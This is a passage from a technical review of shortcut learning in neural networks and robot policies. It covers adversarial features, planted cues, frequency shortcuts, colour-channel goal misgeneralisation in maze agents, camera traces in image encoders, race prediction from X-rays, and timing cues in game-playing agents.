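To test this, they trained a network on mislabelled pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that it should learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on pictures reconstructed to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 21% to 23% on pictures reconstructed with robust classifiers. A second network, trained with consistent wrong labels, should have scored below chance if the features were unrelated,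 but it scored 11% to 14%. A standard network scored 56% to 80% on the same pictures.

So at least some of these features are fragments of visible things, but many others may not be. An augmentation should teach the network to ignore regularities in how the cat photographs were processed, but not the fine texture of whiskers, which is a property of cats. A picture of the perturbation looks like noise in either case, so it doesn't show people which kind of feature the network is using.

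A network's sensitivity to noise may also come from the network itself and not from any feature of the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call perturbations that exploit this weakness adversarial bugs. To identify these bugs, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting points. If a perturbation changes the copies' outputs about as much as replacing the picture with one from another class would, it has probably altered a feature of the data. If their outputs hardly change, the perturbation is probably an adversarial bug.

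Crawford and colleagues then applied the edits used in training, such as cropping, flipping, small rotations and colour changes, to two groups of perturbed pictures. Ordinary perturbed pictures kept the wrong classification 95.1% of the time. Pictures designed to fool only the original network kept it 3.9% of the time, and the network classified 85.7% of them correctly after the edits.

This supports the view that many perturbations, though not all, exploit real features of the data. Among successful attacks, bugs made up a sizable share when the perturbations were very small, while larger perturbations mostly altered features. The result also shows a limit of routine augmentation, because the network had trained with all these edits and the features it learned mostly survived them. Cropping may keep a network from using a fixed pattern like the one in the mug pictures, but the network can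 still find other faint features that cropping leaves intact.

### Planting a cue that nobody can see

Experimenters can add spurious features themselves, which avoids the question of which natural features are spurious. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied changes that people might make to their photographs before posting them online, to stop companies from training on them without permission. The altered photographs look normal, but a network trained on them does badly on unaltered ones.

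Yu and colleagues isolated the invisible changes that four existing techniques make to photographs and tested whether a linear model, which uses only weighted sums of pixels, could match each change to its photograph's label. The model fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the changes, but only 49.9% of the photographs themselves. The changes were therefore much easier for the network to use in predicting the label.

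To check that this was why the techniques worked, the researchers made simpler changes that took seconds to generate. For each class, they drew random numbers clustered around a different point, so that a linear model could tell the classes apart. Each number filled a square of 8 by 8 pixels, and the finished pattern, which differed slightly for every picture, altered pixel values by about 6 levels out of 255.

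A standard network trained on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures scored 13.5% on clean test pictures, compared with 94.7% after normal training. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. The real objects were still plainly visible in every training picture, so the network had the information it needed to learn them. Instead, it learned to rely almost entirely on the planted pattern, which the clean test pictures lacked.

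The squares were essential. When Yu and colleagues gave each pixel its own random value instead, random cropping and flipping protected the network and its accuracy stayed high. This is consistent with the mug pattern, in which a shift of one pixel misaligns the signs. With squares 8 pixels wide, the same shift leaves seven-eighths of each square in place.

The effect also depends on how much of the data contains the cue. When a random 90% of the training pictures had the pattern, the network still reached 85.7% accuracy on clean pictures. Training on the clean 10% alone gave 82.6%, so the altered pictures added little but did no harm. The clean examples forced the network to learn something other than the pattern, much as a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

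The protection disappears when the cue covers a whole class. When every picture in one, three or five classes contained the pattern, accuracy on those classes fell below 3%, while it stayed above 93% on the others. This is closer to what might happen in practice. If one laboratory recorded all the demonstrations of a task, any faint trace of its equipment would be in all of them, and adding clean recordings of other tasks would not help much.

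*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found the same weakness with changes computed from a linear model alone. No pixel changed by more than 8 levels. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 92.1% to 12.8% for one standard network, and to about 20% or less for four other designs. The paper also found that networks trained on such pictures behave more like linear models, as one would expect if they had mostly learned a weighted sum.

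An edit can sometimes remove a planted cue by luck. For patterns made by one older technique, Liu and colleagues found that turning the pictures grey raised accuracy from 24.8% to 89.2%, about the level of a network trained on clean grey pictures, so the cue must have been largely in the colours. Compressing the pictures can also disturb faint patterns. But Liu and colleagues' own patterns remained effective under the augmentations they tried.

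Experiments with planted cues show that networks are susceptible to them, but not how often such cues occur naturally. The experimenters chose patterns that were easy to learn and added them to every picture in a class. A natural cue would usually be less regular and have exceptions, so a network might rely more on the visible object. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are better evidence about natural data because their features came from ordinary photographs, but those features may not be spurious. Neither kind of experiment measures how many faint and unreliable cues a typical dataset contains.

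### Frequency shortcuts

Some natural cues are easier to find when an image is described as a sum of regular wave patterns. Patterns with low spatial frequency form broad areas of light and dark, and those with high spatial frequency form fine detail. A network may recognise a class from a small set of these frequencies, even though an image containing only those frequencies would look like a smudge or a texture to a person. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, call this a frequency shortcut.

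They found such shortcuts by removing one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and recording how much the network's error grew. They then filtered every test picture to keep only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the error most. If the network still recognised the class, those frequencies were enough to identify it. If the network also assigned many pictures from other classes to that class, it was probably using those frequencies as a shortcut.

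Wang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes and compared ordinary training with three augmentation methods. AutoAugment applies a selection of common edits, and AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture. Stylized training repaints pictures in other styles to disrupt their texture, with the aim of making networks rely more on shape. For each class, the table gives the percentage of its filtered pictures that the network still recognised, followed by the percentage of filtered pictures from other classes that the network mistook for that class.

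| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 |
| AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 |
| Stylized | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 |

AutoAugment weakened the shortcuts for zebras and ships. AugMix nearly removed the one for zebras but strengthened the one for ships. Stylized training greatly reduced both but created a new shortcut for Siamese cats. The network now classified more than half of the filtered pictures of other things as cats. Larger networks also had frequency shortcuts.

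The zebra shortcut has an everyday name, stripes. The network confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, and a user who saw that picture could add stripes to a list of shortcuts. The shortcut for cats is an unnameable cue and would be harder to report, because it is a particular combination of frequencies that happens to preserve part of a shape.

A network can score better on unfamiliar pictures while still using the shortcut. Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on paintings, sketches, toys and other depictions of related objects. Stylized training raised average accuracy from 37% to 49% and accuracy on tabby cats from 27% to 49%. But when the researchers filtered these new pictures, the network classified 93% of the tabby cats as cats, along with 74% of everything else. It was still using the shortcut, and some of the apparent improvement may have come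 from the shortcut also working on tabby cats.

A later paper, *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024), makes the stronger claim that earlier augmentation methods lead networks to use more frequency shortcuts, but its own measurements are mixed. With AugMix, the network recognised a class from its filtered pictures 24.2% of the time on average, down from 28.6%, which by the paper's definition means fewer shortcuts. But the average rate of false matches rose from 4.1% to 4.6%, which means more shortcuts. With a method that changes the style of pictures, it rose to 9.0%.

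He and colleagues propose an augmentation that measures which frequencies the network currently depends on and disturbs those. One part alters low frequencies, and the other drops the frequencies the network relies on most. Together they reduced recognition from filtered pictures to 21.2% and false matches to 3.0%. Each part alone increased false matches, to 6.8% and 8.3% respectively. The researchers suggest that disturbing only the low frequencies pushes the network towards shortcuts in the high ones. Removing a named cue can similarly push a network towards other shortcuts.

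### The maze agents that seemed to prefer colour

All of these experiments used classifiers. The clearest case in reinforcement learning began with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, and their mistake appeared easy to name. They seemed to have learned "go to the yellow thing" when the intended goal might have been "go to the line".

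*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) identifies a problem with the original test. The software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In large mazes this left objects only a few pixels wide, and some vanished. The line was missing about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent that chose the gem may have had no line in its input.

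They therefore built a simpler version with small mazes, objects that never vanished and no dead ends, so an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. They tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes and measured how many steps it took and which object it reached first. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and one moving at random needed about 96, so the researchers could tell a capable agent with the wrong goal from one that failed to navigate. Agents sometimes crossed the other object by accident, so reaching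 one object first 80% of the time counted as a full preference for it.

Given a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most remained fully capable. A learned preference for yellow would not easily explain why a green line attracted agents more than a red one. When the line was blue, some agents lost their ability to navigate.

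Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. Each pixel is stored as three numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value for red and green and zero for blue. An agent trained to find a yellow line can therefore use the red numbers alone, the green numbers alone or some combination. Nothing in training favours one of these solutions over another.

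An agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a red line in a maze with a black background, because red and black both have a green value of zero. If it is offered a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, and an observer concludes that it cares about colour. If it is offered a green line and a yellow gem, it receives equally strong signals from both, and it may choose the line because that has the shape from training. The observer would then conclude that the same agent cares about shape. An agent that uses only the red channel would make the opposite choices.

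The researchers tested this account. In the original mazes, the background textures were not equally strong in all three channels, which might explain why red and green lines gave such different results. So they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

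If the channel explains the apparent preference for colour, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, and one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. This is good evidence that the channel matters, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

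Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains any information about the line. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, since both are equally strong in the red channel and only the line has the right shape. About half of the agents went for the gem, and the researchers say they can't explain why. The channel is clearly part of the explanation for what these agents learned, but not all of it.

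Suppose someone applied the procedure of Peng and colleagues to the agent that uses the green channel. The user sees it pass a red line and go to a yellow gem, and says that colour shouldn't matter. The agent is actually following the green value, which can be the same in colours that look very different to a person, so this plausible diagnosis misses the cause. If the software recoloured the line green, cyan and white as well as yellow, all four versions would have the maximum green value. The agent would find every one of them through the green channel, so training would have no errors to correct. The user might even test the agent on these colours and conclude that it had learned to ignore colour.

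Adding red, blue or magenta lines would break the cue, because those colours contain no green. A user who misunderstood the fault could therefore still repair the agent by adding a wide enough range of colours, provided the range happened to include the right ones. An engineer who knew about the channel could choose those colours deliberately, but someone watching the agent would see only a yellow gem and a red line.

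A diagnosis of one trained agent may also fail to apply to the next. Agents with the same training procedure used different channels, so a user who correctly identified the green channel in one could be wrong about its replacement. This complicates the method of Crawford and colleagues, which treats a weakness that other copies don't share as a bug in one network. They acknowledge that the method depends on copies learning similar things. In the maze, an agent relied on the green channel because of a real regularity in its training data, yet a copy that used the red channel would not have shared that reliance.

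Some differences between agents were so rare that a small sample would probably miss them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is equally strong in all three color channels. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. It differed from the other 511 only in its random seed.

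## Traces of the camera and of image processing

Researchers planted many of the invisible patterns described so far, but cameras also leave patterns in ordinary pictures unintentionally. An acquisition trace is a pattern that comes from the camera, its settings or later processing such as compression, and not from the scene. If the camera or its settings differ between tasks, these traces can predict what a robot should do.

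### How a camera marks a picture

A lens bends different colours of light by slightly different amounts, so the red, green and blue parts of a picture don't line up exactly, and the mismatch usually grows towards the edges. The sensor's pixels also don't all respond equally to light. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive gives a brightness of 101 where its neighbours give 100, and it does so at the same place in every picture from that camera. A longer exposure lets in more light but blurs a moving gripper, and a higher ISO setting, which makes the sensor more sensitive, usually makes the picture noisier.

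Software then changes the picture. Shrinking it to half its width and height by averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels also halves any noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, so the result is smoother than a picture taken at the smaller size. JPEG compression divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each square as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strengths of these patterns, more coarsely at lower quality settings. It can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which people rarely notice.

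In the factory example, each side had its own camera, and laboratories can differ in the same way. If one laboratory films a robot opening drawers and another films a robot wiping tables, every trace of the first laboratory's camera coincides with pulling a handle. If the second laboratory later buys the same camera model, with the same lens and compression, its robot might reach for drawers.

Policies often receive much smaller pictures than the camera takes, and shrinking a picture weakens fine traces but does not necessarily remove them. If the faint mug pattern filled a frame of 672 by 672 pixels, with the same noise as before, its signal would be about 67 times the noise. Averaging each 8-by-8 block of pixels would shrink the frame to 84 by 84, the input size of one policy that Xing and colleagues tested, and leave the signal at 8.4 times the noise.

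### What pretrained encoders retain

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other software can use to recognise or compare pictures. Vision-language-action models start with such an encoder, so any information it keeps about the camera may be available to the policy.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders without training them further. Some had learned from class labels, some from unlabelled pictures, and others, including the widely used CLIP models, from matching pictures with text. For each encoder, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding, to predict how software had processed a picture.

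The processing included six combinations of JPEG quality and colour resolution, three levels of sharpening and three sizes. On ImageNet pictures, probes on vision-language encoders could predict each of these with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% by guessing for compression and 33% for sharpening and size. The resizing formula, one of four used to compute the new pixels, was harder to predict, but the best encoders still did well above chance.

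Camera settings are harder to study because people photograph different things with different cameras. A probe might infer a long lens from the bird in the picture. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the settings stored in each file, and covered the central 95% of each picture, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognising ImageNet objects. They also made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training set and the test set, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising one person's habits.

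The probes predicted camera settings well above chance even from the remaining border. Random guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time, but every vision-language encoder exceeded 20%, and some passed 30%. Accuracy was higher when the researchers covered less of the picture, which suggests that content correlates with camera settings and that the control was necessary.

A probe shows that an embedding contains information, but not whether that information affects recognition. To test this, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the most similar embeddings in a training set. For a strongly compressed test picture of a dog, one arrangement gave the dogs in the training set the same compression and all the other pictures a different one, so the trace agreed with the true class. In the opposite arrangement, every picture except the dogs had the same compression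 as the test picture. If the encoder ignored compression, both arrangements would give the same results.

The results differed greatly for some encoders. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. The choice of resizing formula mostly made little difference. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, and encoders trained on unlabelled pictures were the least.

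A more common robustness test, in which all the training pictures have one kind of processing and the test picture has another, would have missed most of this. Accuracy in that test was typically only slightly lower than with identical processing. The trace made every training picture less similar to the test picture, so it didn't favour any class.

The agreeing and conflicting arrangements are artificial, since the researchers built a separate training set for each test picture. But robot data can come close to the conflicting arrangement if each task was recorded with a different camera and the robot is then asked to do one task while seeing through the other task's camera.

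Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with a non-smartphone camera, usually an older one. Given one picture, each encoder had to find the other picture of the same subject in a collection. All the encoders did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder that was almost perfect in the easier condition ranked the right picture first less than 85% of the time in the harder one. This is good evidence that the type of camera can outweigh what a picture shows, but weaker evidence about imperceptible cues, because some of the older cameras date from 2004 to 2008 and a person might notice the difference between their pictures and a smartphone's.

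The encoders trained on unlabelled pictures had generally learned from heavily augmented images. To test whether this explained their weaker traces, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. These augmentations greatly reduced how accurately the probes identified processing and how much processing affected recognition. They reduced the traces of camera settings less, and less consistently.

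This worked without anyone having to identify a compression setting or a camera, which favours broad augmentation. But augmentation isn't the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, retained less information about compression even though it did not use heavy augmentation. The edits also suited some traces better than others. Blurring directly disturbs the fine detail that sharpening and compression alter, but it is less obvious why it should hide a camera's manufacturer.

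### How a network found its place on the lens

Chromatic aberration, the mismatch between colours, surprised researchers who had already tried to prevent shortcuts. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) showed a network two square patches from the same photograph and trained it to predict in which of eight directions the second lay from the first. They hoped that it would have to learn about objects, since recognising a cat, for example, helps to place its ear relative to its eye.

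"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same photograph. The researchers expected it to use lines or textures that continue from one patch to the next, so they left a gap of about half a patch and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels. But when they looked up which patches the network treated as similar, some matches had unrelated content and shared only their position in the photograph and similar colour fringes. In some cameras, one colour, usually green, shrinks towards the centre of the picture relative to the others, so the fringes indicate where on the lens a patch came from. Locating both patches this way gives the network their relative position.

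To confirm this, the researchers trained a network to predict a patch's position directly. It wasn't very accurate overall, but on the best 10% of images its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

One of their two remedies removes the difference between green and magenta from every pixel. With a = (−1, 2, −1) for red, green and blue, it replaces a colour c with

c − a(a · c) / 6

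A slightly green pixel of (100, 130, 100) becomes a grey (110, 110, 110), and a slightly magenta one of (130, 100, 130) becomes a grey (120, 120, 120). The change is almost unnoticeable in a photograph. It raised the error on the best 10% of images only to 0.321, so by that measure the network kept about 43% of its advantage over guessing the centre. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from legitimate content, since sky is usually near the top, and choosing the best images also overstates the network's accuracy.

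The other remedy keeps one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise. This removes the cue more thoroughly, because a single channel can't show a mismatch between colours. Yet the two remedies led to similar object-detection scores, 45.7 and 46.3, so the part of the cue that the first remedy left in place apparently did little harm to detection.

When channels are dropped, the network never processes the colours together. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, point out that this is a drawback for recognising birds, where patterns of colour are important. They instead blurred the colour information over squares of 13 by 13 pixels and left the brightness unchanged. People are poor at seeing fine detail in colour, so the blurred pictures often look the same as the originals, though strongly coloured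 areas sometimes bleed or fade.

Mundhenk and colleagues also turned some pictures upside down. A fringe that had indicated the upper left could then indicate the lower right, so a network that relied on fringes alone would be wrong half the time. With four rotations, it would be wrong three-quarters of the time. But they also trained the network to predict each picture's orientation. A network that can infer the orientation from the content could correct for the rotation and keep using the fringes.

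Chromatic aberration is sometimes visible, as Mundhenk and colleagues show around the head of a goldfish. In such pictures, people can see the cue but don't notice it. Doersch and colleagues found it because the objects in the patches didn't explain the network's matches, and they knew enough about lenses to recognise what the patches had in common.

### Race and diet in X-rays

Medical datasets often combine images from several hospitals, each with its own machines and mix of patients. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a 2023 review, describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that learned which institution an X-ray came from. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting such shortcuts, lists a case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip-fracture labels. It warns that a shortcut in a pretrained model can spread to many later uses.

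Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied a case in which nobody could name the cue the networks were using, as they could with a hospital or scanner. Earlier work had found that diagnostic models wrongly classified patients from some groups as healthy more often, even when the models' only input was the X-ray. Most radiologists assumed that an X-ray doesn't show a patient's race. To test whether it does, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race.

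They measured success by the probability that a network ranks a random patient from the group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On X-rays this probability was between 0.91 and 0.99, and the networks remained accurate on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

The researchers then tested the explanations they could think of. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, breast density with age scored 0.61, and diagnoses scored at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. When the researchers cut off the brightest parts of the image to remove information about bone density, the score was still about 0.95, although some bone may have remained. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Disease may therefore have contributed more than it appeared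 to in the other tests, or the balanced data may have been harder to learn from.

The researchers couldn't trace the information to a particular part of the image either. In most cases, the networks performed almost as well on one-ninth of an X-ray as on the whole. They still performed well after a filter removed so much coarse structure that the team's radiologists couldn't tell the picture was an X-ray. Blurring reduced the score to between 0.64 and 0.72 but didn't eliminate the information. The researchers concluded that it might be impossible to make a diagnostic model "colorblind" by removing the features that indicate race.

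Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital could also predict race, so differences between machines can't be the whole explanation. Differences in how staff use the same machine might still contribute. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) gives evidence that acquisition settings play a part, and reports that limiting their influence reduces the bias in missed diagnoses. Researchers could therefore name part of the cue two years after the original study, but the reduction in bias doesn't show that the settings account for everything the networks detect.

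In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the information about race lies in the greyscale intensities of the pixels rather than in the anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues found that the average brightness of different tissues predicted race no better than chance, so simple averages can't be enough. The full distribution of brightness levels contains more information, which a radiologist looking for an unusual rib or heart would not find.

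A network's ability to predict race doesn't prove that it uses race in a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues inferred the danger by combining their own study with earlier ones, and didn't measure any new disparities.

The characteristic in their experiments could plausibly affect the body or the way staff take an image. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes a more absurd case from 2024. Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans, and it achieved moderate accuracy. They also produced saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most, but the maps were spurious. The network probably used something that varied with diet, perhaps body build or the clinic's equipment. Knowing that the label was "refried beans" wouldn't help anyone find and remove that cue, because the beans themselves don't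 appear in the X-rays.

### The robot that followed its camera

The clearest evidence from robots concerns the camera's position. Xing and colleagues' robot arm followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, a shortcut it had learned from only 20 demonstrations of each pairing of viewpoint and instruction. Both objects were on the table in every recording, so the viewpoint did not determine which objects the arm could see.

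Anyone comparing the two cameras' pictures can see the difference in viewpoint, so this cue is unnoticed rather than imperceptible. Xing and colleagues score the correlation as 4 / (C + 4), where C is the variation, in bits, inside the two halves of the data. As the data become more varied, the score falls from 1 at C = 0 to one third at C = 8 and 0.2 at C = 16.

The viewpoint still identifies the half with certainty, and the raw mutual information (how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other) stays at 1 bit, but the total variation grows. If each factor has 4 bits of entropy within each half, it has 5 bits overall, because which half an example came from adds one more. The score is then 1 / 5 = 0.2.

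More variety can still make the cue less useful. If each camera sees a bowl in only one position, the viewpoint determines where to reach. With 16 equally likely positions per camera, a policy that used only the viewpoint would choose correctly one time in 16. To do better, it would have to find the bowl in the image, though it could still use the viewpoint to rule out half the positions.

Overlap between the halves should weaken the correlation further. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on the score that falls to zero when the halves share all their values. The limit holds if each shared value is equally common in both halves, but it can fail otherwise. For example, two laboratories might both use a left and a right camera and both record drawers and tables. The first uses the left camera 90% of the time and, independently, records drawers 90% of the time. The second does each 10%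 of the time. In the pooled data, guessing "drawer" for the left camera and "table" for the right is correct 82% of the time, and the score is 0.32, although the limit is 0. A few recordings of every combination are therefore not enough to make the viewpoint uninformative.

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in simulation, where a robot arm had to move a bowl from various starting positions to a plate. Each half of the training data paired one range of viewpoints with one set of positions, and the test swapped the pairings. They used π0, a smaller vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction. Policies relied less on the viewpoint as a shortcut when the ranges of viewpoints were wider or closer together. In some settings, policies went from always failing on the swapped pairings to sometimes succeeding, and they usually stopped following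 the viewpoint before they learned to do the task. Widening the ranges also brought their nearest edges closer together, so the benefit of wider ranges may come partly from the shorter distance rather than the greater variety.

More starting positions helped the two models that received instructions, but they did not help Diffusion Policy. In another test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but used different viewpoints for each task, and MiniVLA's success on new pairings fell to zero. A laboratory that sets up a new camera for every task would add the same kind of variety.

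Xing and colleagues use a linear model to explain why distance matters. Suppose the right answer is +1 or −1, the relevant factor always equals the answer, and the irrelevant factor is always three times the answer, so both predict it perfectly. In the first step of training from zero, the weight on the irrelevant factor grows three times as fast. Since its values are also three times as large, the irrelevant factor contributes nine times as much to the output as the relevant one. By the same reasoning, a faint camera trace should be at a disadvantage. But the policy works with the encoder's numbers, not directly with the pixels, and Ramos and colleagues' results show that an encoder can give considerable weight to a subtle difference in processing.

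On the real arm, evaluators watched videos and scored each attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear one and 0 for none. The original policy averaged 0.6 on mismatched pairings. The artificial views from the other camera's position reduced this to 0.15, and the real recordings of a third object to 0. The arm still failed a quarter of the time after the second repair, but the evaluators didn't attribute those failures to the viewpoint. With only ten attempts per condition, the exact difference between the repairs is uncertain.

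Generated views may create a new shortcut. After this augmentation, left-hand views of the first task are real and left-hand views of the second are generated, while the reverse is true on the right. If the generator leaves a detectable mark, the viewpoint and the mark together still identify the task. A policy that had learned this combination would follow the viewpoint again on real pictures. Xing and colleagues didn't test for this, but it could be one reason the generated views worked less well than new recordings.

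They also tried swapping objects. They had recorded a banana from the left on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon from the right without a tablecloth. Software cut out each object, filled in the background and pasted the other object in its place. The resulting policy was much less prone to the shortcut. The swap changes the relevant factor but not the surroundings, so every trace in the background now appears with both objects, whether or not anyone has noticed it, and only the pasted object keeps the trace of its original camera.

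None of these experiments tested whether a robot policy follows an imperceptible camera trace. Ramos and colleagues showed that encoders retain subtle traces, which can affect recognition. Xing and colleagues showed that a policy can follow a visible property of the camera. From these results, it seems likely that a policy could also learn to follow a faint one. To test this directly, researchers could film the same scenes from the same position with two cameras, pair each camera with one task during training, and then swap the cameras between tasks at test time.

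Large robot collections are structured in a way that could allow such a shortcut. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment and found that their images formed separate clusters with little overlap. Of 182,158 task instructions, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset, although many differently worded instructions described similar skills. They compared the images with two encoders, one of them SigLIP, so some of the separation may come from the cameras rather than the scenes.

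Correlations also arise within a single laboratory. In one sub-dataset, the background changed as people moved around the room, which happened to coincide with changes of task. In another, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, and Xing and colleagues concluded that this created no shortcut.

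## Timing and the policy's own past actions

The camera patterns, shadows and colour fringes in the earlier examples all appear in single images. A policy acts over time, so it can also use cues that appear only across a sequence. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee from recordings in which a demonstrator presses the button, waits for the cup to fill and lifts it. The machine always takes 20 seconds to fill the cup, so "lift when the cup is full" and "lift after 20 seconds" give the same actions in every recording. With a slower machine, a robot that had learned the second rule would lift the cup when it was only half full.

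A policy can keep track of time using a window of recent images, a memory or a clock. Many robot policies also receive proprioceptive readings, measurements of the robot's own joints or gripper position, which indicate how far the arm has moved through a familiar movement. The demonstrator's rhythm can also be a cue. If someone always pauses before closing the gripper, the pause predicts the grip whether or not the fingers are around the handle. Because people usually move smoothly, the last action is often a good guess at the next one.

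These are typically unnoticed cues, and a tool that only edits pictures can't vary most of them.

### The timer in Sonic

In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, a character runs through levels from left to right. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 of these levels, rewarded them for horizontal progress and stopped when the reward reached 5,000. They then used saliency maps to see which parts of the screen influenced the agents' actions. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner.

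Because the game always responds to the same actions in the same way, an agent that has settled into a routine will reach the same pit at the same moment in every attempt. It can then use the on-screen timer to decide when to jump.

Saliency maps can mislead, as they did with the knee X-rays, so the researchers also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached 5,000, the full training target, without seeing the character, the enemies or the ground. This shows that the scoreboard contained enough information to reach the target, but it doesn't prove that an agent that saw the whole screen would rely on it.

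In a third test, the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, gains of about 8% and 11%. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gains. But the scores were still far below 5,000, so the timer was probably only a small part of the problem. The comparison with 5,000 isn't exact, because the test levels had their own starting positions.

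The maps had also highlighted clouds and background textures. The scenery moves backward as the character runs forward, so its position also shows how far the agent has come. Once the researchers suspected the timer, they could remove it just by covering it with a rectangle. The scenery is much harder to cover because it fills the screen around the things the agent needs to see.

### Replaying a memorised sequence

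An agent may not need to look at the screen if a game is fully predictable. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing agents, originally started each game in the same state, and the same sequence of actions almost always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) shows how well an agent can do by exploiting this.

Their demonstration uses an algorithm called the Brute, which records every sequence of actions it has played and the points that followed. It then repeats the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for something better. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent. It also scored higher in Space Invaders, 1,432 to 673, but did worse than DQN in the other three games.

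Machado and colleagues then introduced sticky actions. At every step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice. Holding down a button still works, but each change of action may start late. If a memorised sequence contains 20 changes, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

The Brute's average fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders. DQN lost at most 11% of its score in any of the five games, so it had apparently learned to respond to the screen. The random delays made every memorised sequence unreliable at once, so nobody had to find out which cue the Brute used to keep its place.

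Other kinds of randomness work less well than sticky actions. If a game begins with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, the rest is still fully predictable, and methods like the Brute still score highly. Replacing some actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it also hurts agents that play well. In Q\*bert, one wrong jump takes the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, a careful agent can stop pressing the button before it lands on the edge, so the last jump will probably not repeat.

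Sticky actions typically reduce scores, though in tests with *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework that turns them on by default, the stronger of two agents still scored higher. Sticky actions also wouldn't completely remove a cue like the Sonic timer. With a 25% chance of repetition, a new action starts only a third of a step late on average, so a clock on the screen would still roughly indicate progress.

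### Why copying the last action scores well

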